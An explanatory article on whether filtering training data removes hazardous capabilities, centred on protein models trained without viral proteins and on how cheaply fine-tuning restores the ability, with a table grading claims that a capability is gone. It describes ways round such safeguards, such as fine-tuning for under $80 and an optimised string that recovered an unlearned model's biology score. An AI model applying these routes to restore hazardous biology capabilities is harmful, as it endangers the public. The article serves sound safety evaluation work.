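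The researchers trained models of five sizes on about 50 million proteins, using the design of ESM-2, a widely used protein model. Their narrowest filter removed the virus families that infect humans, 0.11% of the data. Wider filters removed all virus families that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms (0.26%), then all viruses (0.88%), then all viruses plus non-viral proteins that resemble viral ones (4.8%).

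They measured prediction error as

error = −average of log p(hidden amino acid given the rest of the chain).

An increase of 0.173 means that the typical probability of the right amino acid fell by a factor of e^0.173, or about 1.19. The researchers also ranked mutations by their predicted effect and calculated the correlation with laboratory measurements, where 1 is a perfect match. The first two results columns show the effects of removing all viruses, and the last shows the further increase in error after removing the similar proteins too.

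| Parameters | Increase in error on viral proteins | Change in mutation correlation for viral proteins | Further increase in error without similar proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 | 0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 | 0.001 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 | 0.012 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 | 0.036 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 | 0.086 |

Error on non-viral proteins changed by no more than 0.008, so the filter was selective. The filter also had a larger effect in larger models, because unfiltered models improved faster on viruses with size. A third test, predicting which parts of a folded protein touch, showed a similar pattern.

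The averages hide large differences between viruses. Retroviruses accounted for about 77.5% of the added error in the largest model. In the 650-million-parameter model, removing all viruses from the training data raised the error on influenza A by only 0.008. The unfiltered models predicted retroviruses best, so filtering could raise the error most there, and much less on viruses the models would barely have learned to predict anyway.

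Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had removed. The full run used 1.31 billion tokens, 0.4% as many as the original training. The computation is roughly six operations per parameter per token, so for the largest model it comes to

6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (1.31 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations.

That is about 20 hours on one H100, a processor commonly used for AI, or $79 at $4 an hour. The largest model matched its unfiltered counterpart at predicting hidden amino acids after between $47 and $79 of computing. It recovered its ability to predict mutations for less than a third of the $79. Smaller models cost less to restore, and the smallest had recovered by the first check. The recovered models did slightly worse on non-viral proteins than before.

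These prices exclude the cost of finding the data, which is small for proteins because most of the data is public. Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that one of O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning runs would cost about $50. They treat this as roughly the price of undoing that filter, but O'Brien and colleagues reported that their models resisted that much training.

Recovery here meant that the protein models learned about viruses for the first time, from data the researchers supplied, rather than revealing hidden knowledge as models can after unlearning. The filter had worked about as intended, but a determined person could still reverse its effect for less than $80.

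### Whether the ability grew back from related proteins

A filtered model might also rebuild a missing ability from related material that the developer kept. The last column of the table above suggests that this happened during the original training. Removing all viruses left about 1.9 million similar non-viral proteins in the data. When the researchers removed those as well, the largest model's total increase in error went from 0.173 to 0.259, so the similar proteins had offset about a third of the damage. They made almost no difference in the two smallest models.

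The 650-million-parameter model didn't readily generalise from one virus family to another. When the researchers removed only some families from its training data, it got worse mainly on those families, although it still trained on the rest.

They also tested whether later training on harmless data would restore the ability. They took the largest model trained without viruses or similar proteins and fine-tuned it on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins. Its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the original gap with the unfiltered model.

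That figure overstates the rebuilding, because the same training also improved the unfiltered model. The gap between the two models fell only from 0.116 to 0.091. About two-thirds of the filtered model's gain was therefore a general improvement at judging mutations, and only the remaining 0.025 narrowed the gap. On 16 other sets of viral measurements, the gap narrowed by a similar amount, from 0.154 to 0.123. Related data can restore a little of the ability, but nearly all of the full recovery depended on viral proteins.

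Another experiment left retroviruses out of the fine-tuning data. The models recovered their ability with other viruses after about the same amount of fine-tuning, so that recovery didn't depend on retrovirus data. The experiment mainly tested the models on those other viruses, so it can't show whether they would recover an ability with retroviruses without seeing any examples of them.

### What it can mean to say that a capability is gone

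A developer who says that a capability is gone could be making any of four claims, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Absent under ordinary prompts | The model fails ordinary questions and tasks | A different prompt could bring it out |
| Absent under input search | A determined search for prompts recovers no more than it would from a model never taught the material | Further training could restore it |
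| Not restored within a stated budget of fine-tuning | The model still fails after a stated amount of training on stated data | More training or better data could restore it |
| Indistinguishable from a model never taught it | Outputs, internal activity and relearning speed all match those of such a model | Someone could teach it, or supply the facts in a prompt |

The RMU version of Zephyr supports a claim only about ordinary prompts, because Łucki and colleagues recovered much of its biology score with an optimised string. *Deep Ignorance* supports a claim about fine-tuning on up to 305 million tokens of hazardous biology. The model from which Shilov and colleagues deleted weights comes closest to matching one never taught the material, but it is a small model and the match is mainly in relearning speed.

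The table is ordered by how much is missing from the weights, not by how safe the model is. Apart from anything the filter missed, the protein models had never learned about viruses, so they meet the strongest standard almost by definition. They would still fail a fine-tuning test with a budget of $80. A budget also means little unless the developer says what data it covers, since fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles had no effect on the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

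### What developers and evaluators have claimed

OpenAI filtered the training data of gpt-oss, the language models whose weights it released in August 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the company's documentation says it removed harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". A description of the filtering doesn't show what the models can do, so on its own it doesn't support even the claim about ordinary prompts.

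The developers of Evo 2, an open model of DNA, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, says in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that such filtering slows or deters attackers but does not block them. Testing that claim requires specifying how much fine-tuning an attacker can do. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI models, found that only 1.4% of notable biological models other than language models had any safeguards.

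In a University of Oxford (2025) press release, Stephen Casper, who co-led the *Deep Ignorance* study, said the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". Taken literally, this goes further than any claim in the table, because a model can still be taught something it has never learned. The experiments support only the narrower claim that the model didn't acquire the knowledge during the further training tested. Kyle O'Brien, the other co-leader, has written that filtering alone is not enough to make open models safe, and worries that companies treat it as a robust solution.

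Anthropic says that deleting a removable module worked "about as effectively as never having trained on that data at all". The comparison with filtered models supports this for prediction error and a small amount of fine-tuning. Roland and colleagues suggest that developers could delete hazardous modules before releasing a model's weights, but that would first require a much larger fine-tuning test.

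Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard, and that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data. They are somewhat encouraged that the models generalised little between virus families, because an attacker would then need data on the particular family. However, most of the relevant protein data is already public, so restricting access to it would mainly help with unpublished sequences.
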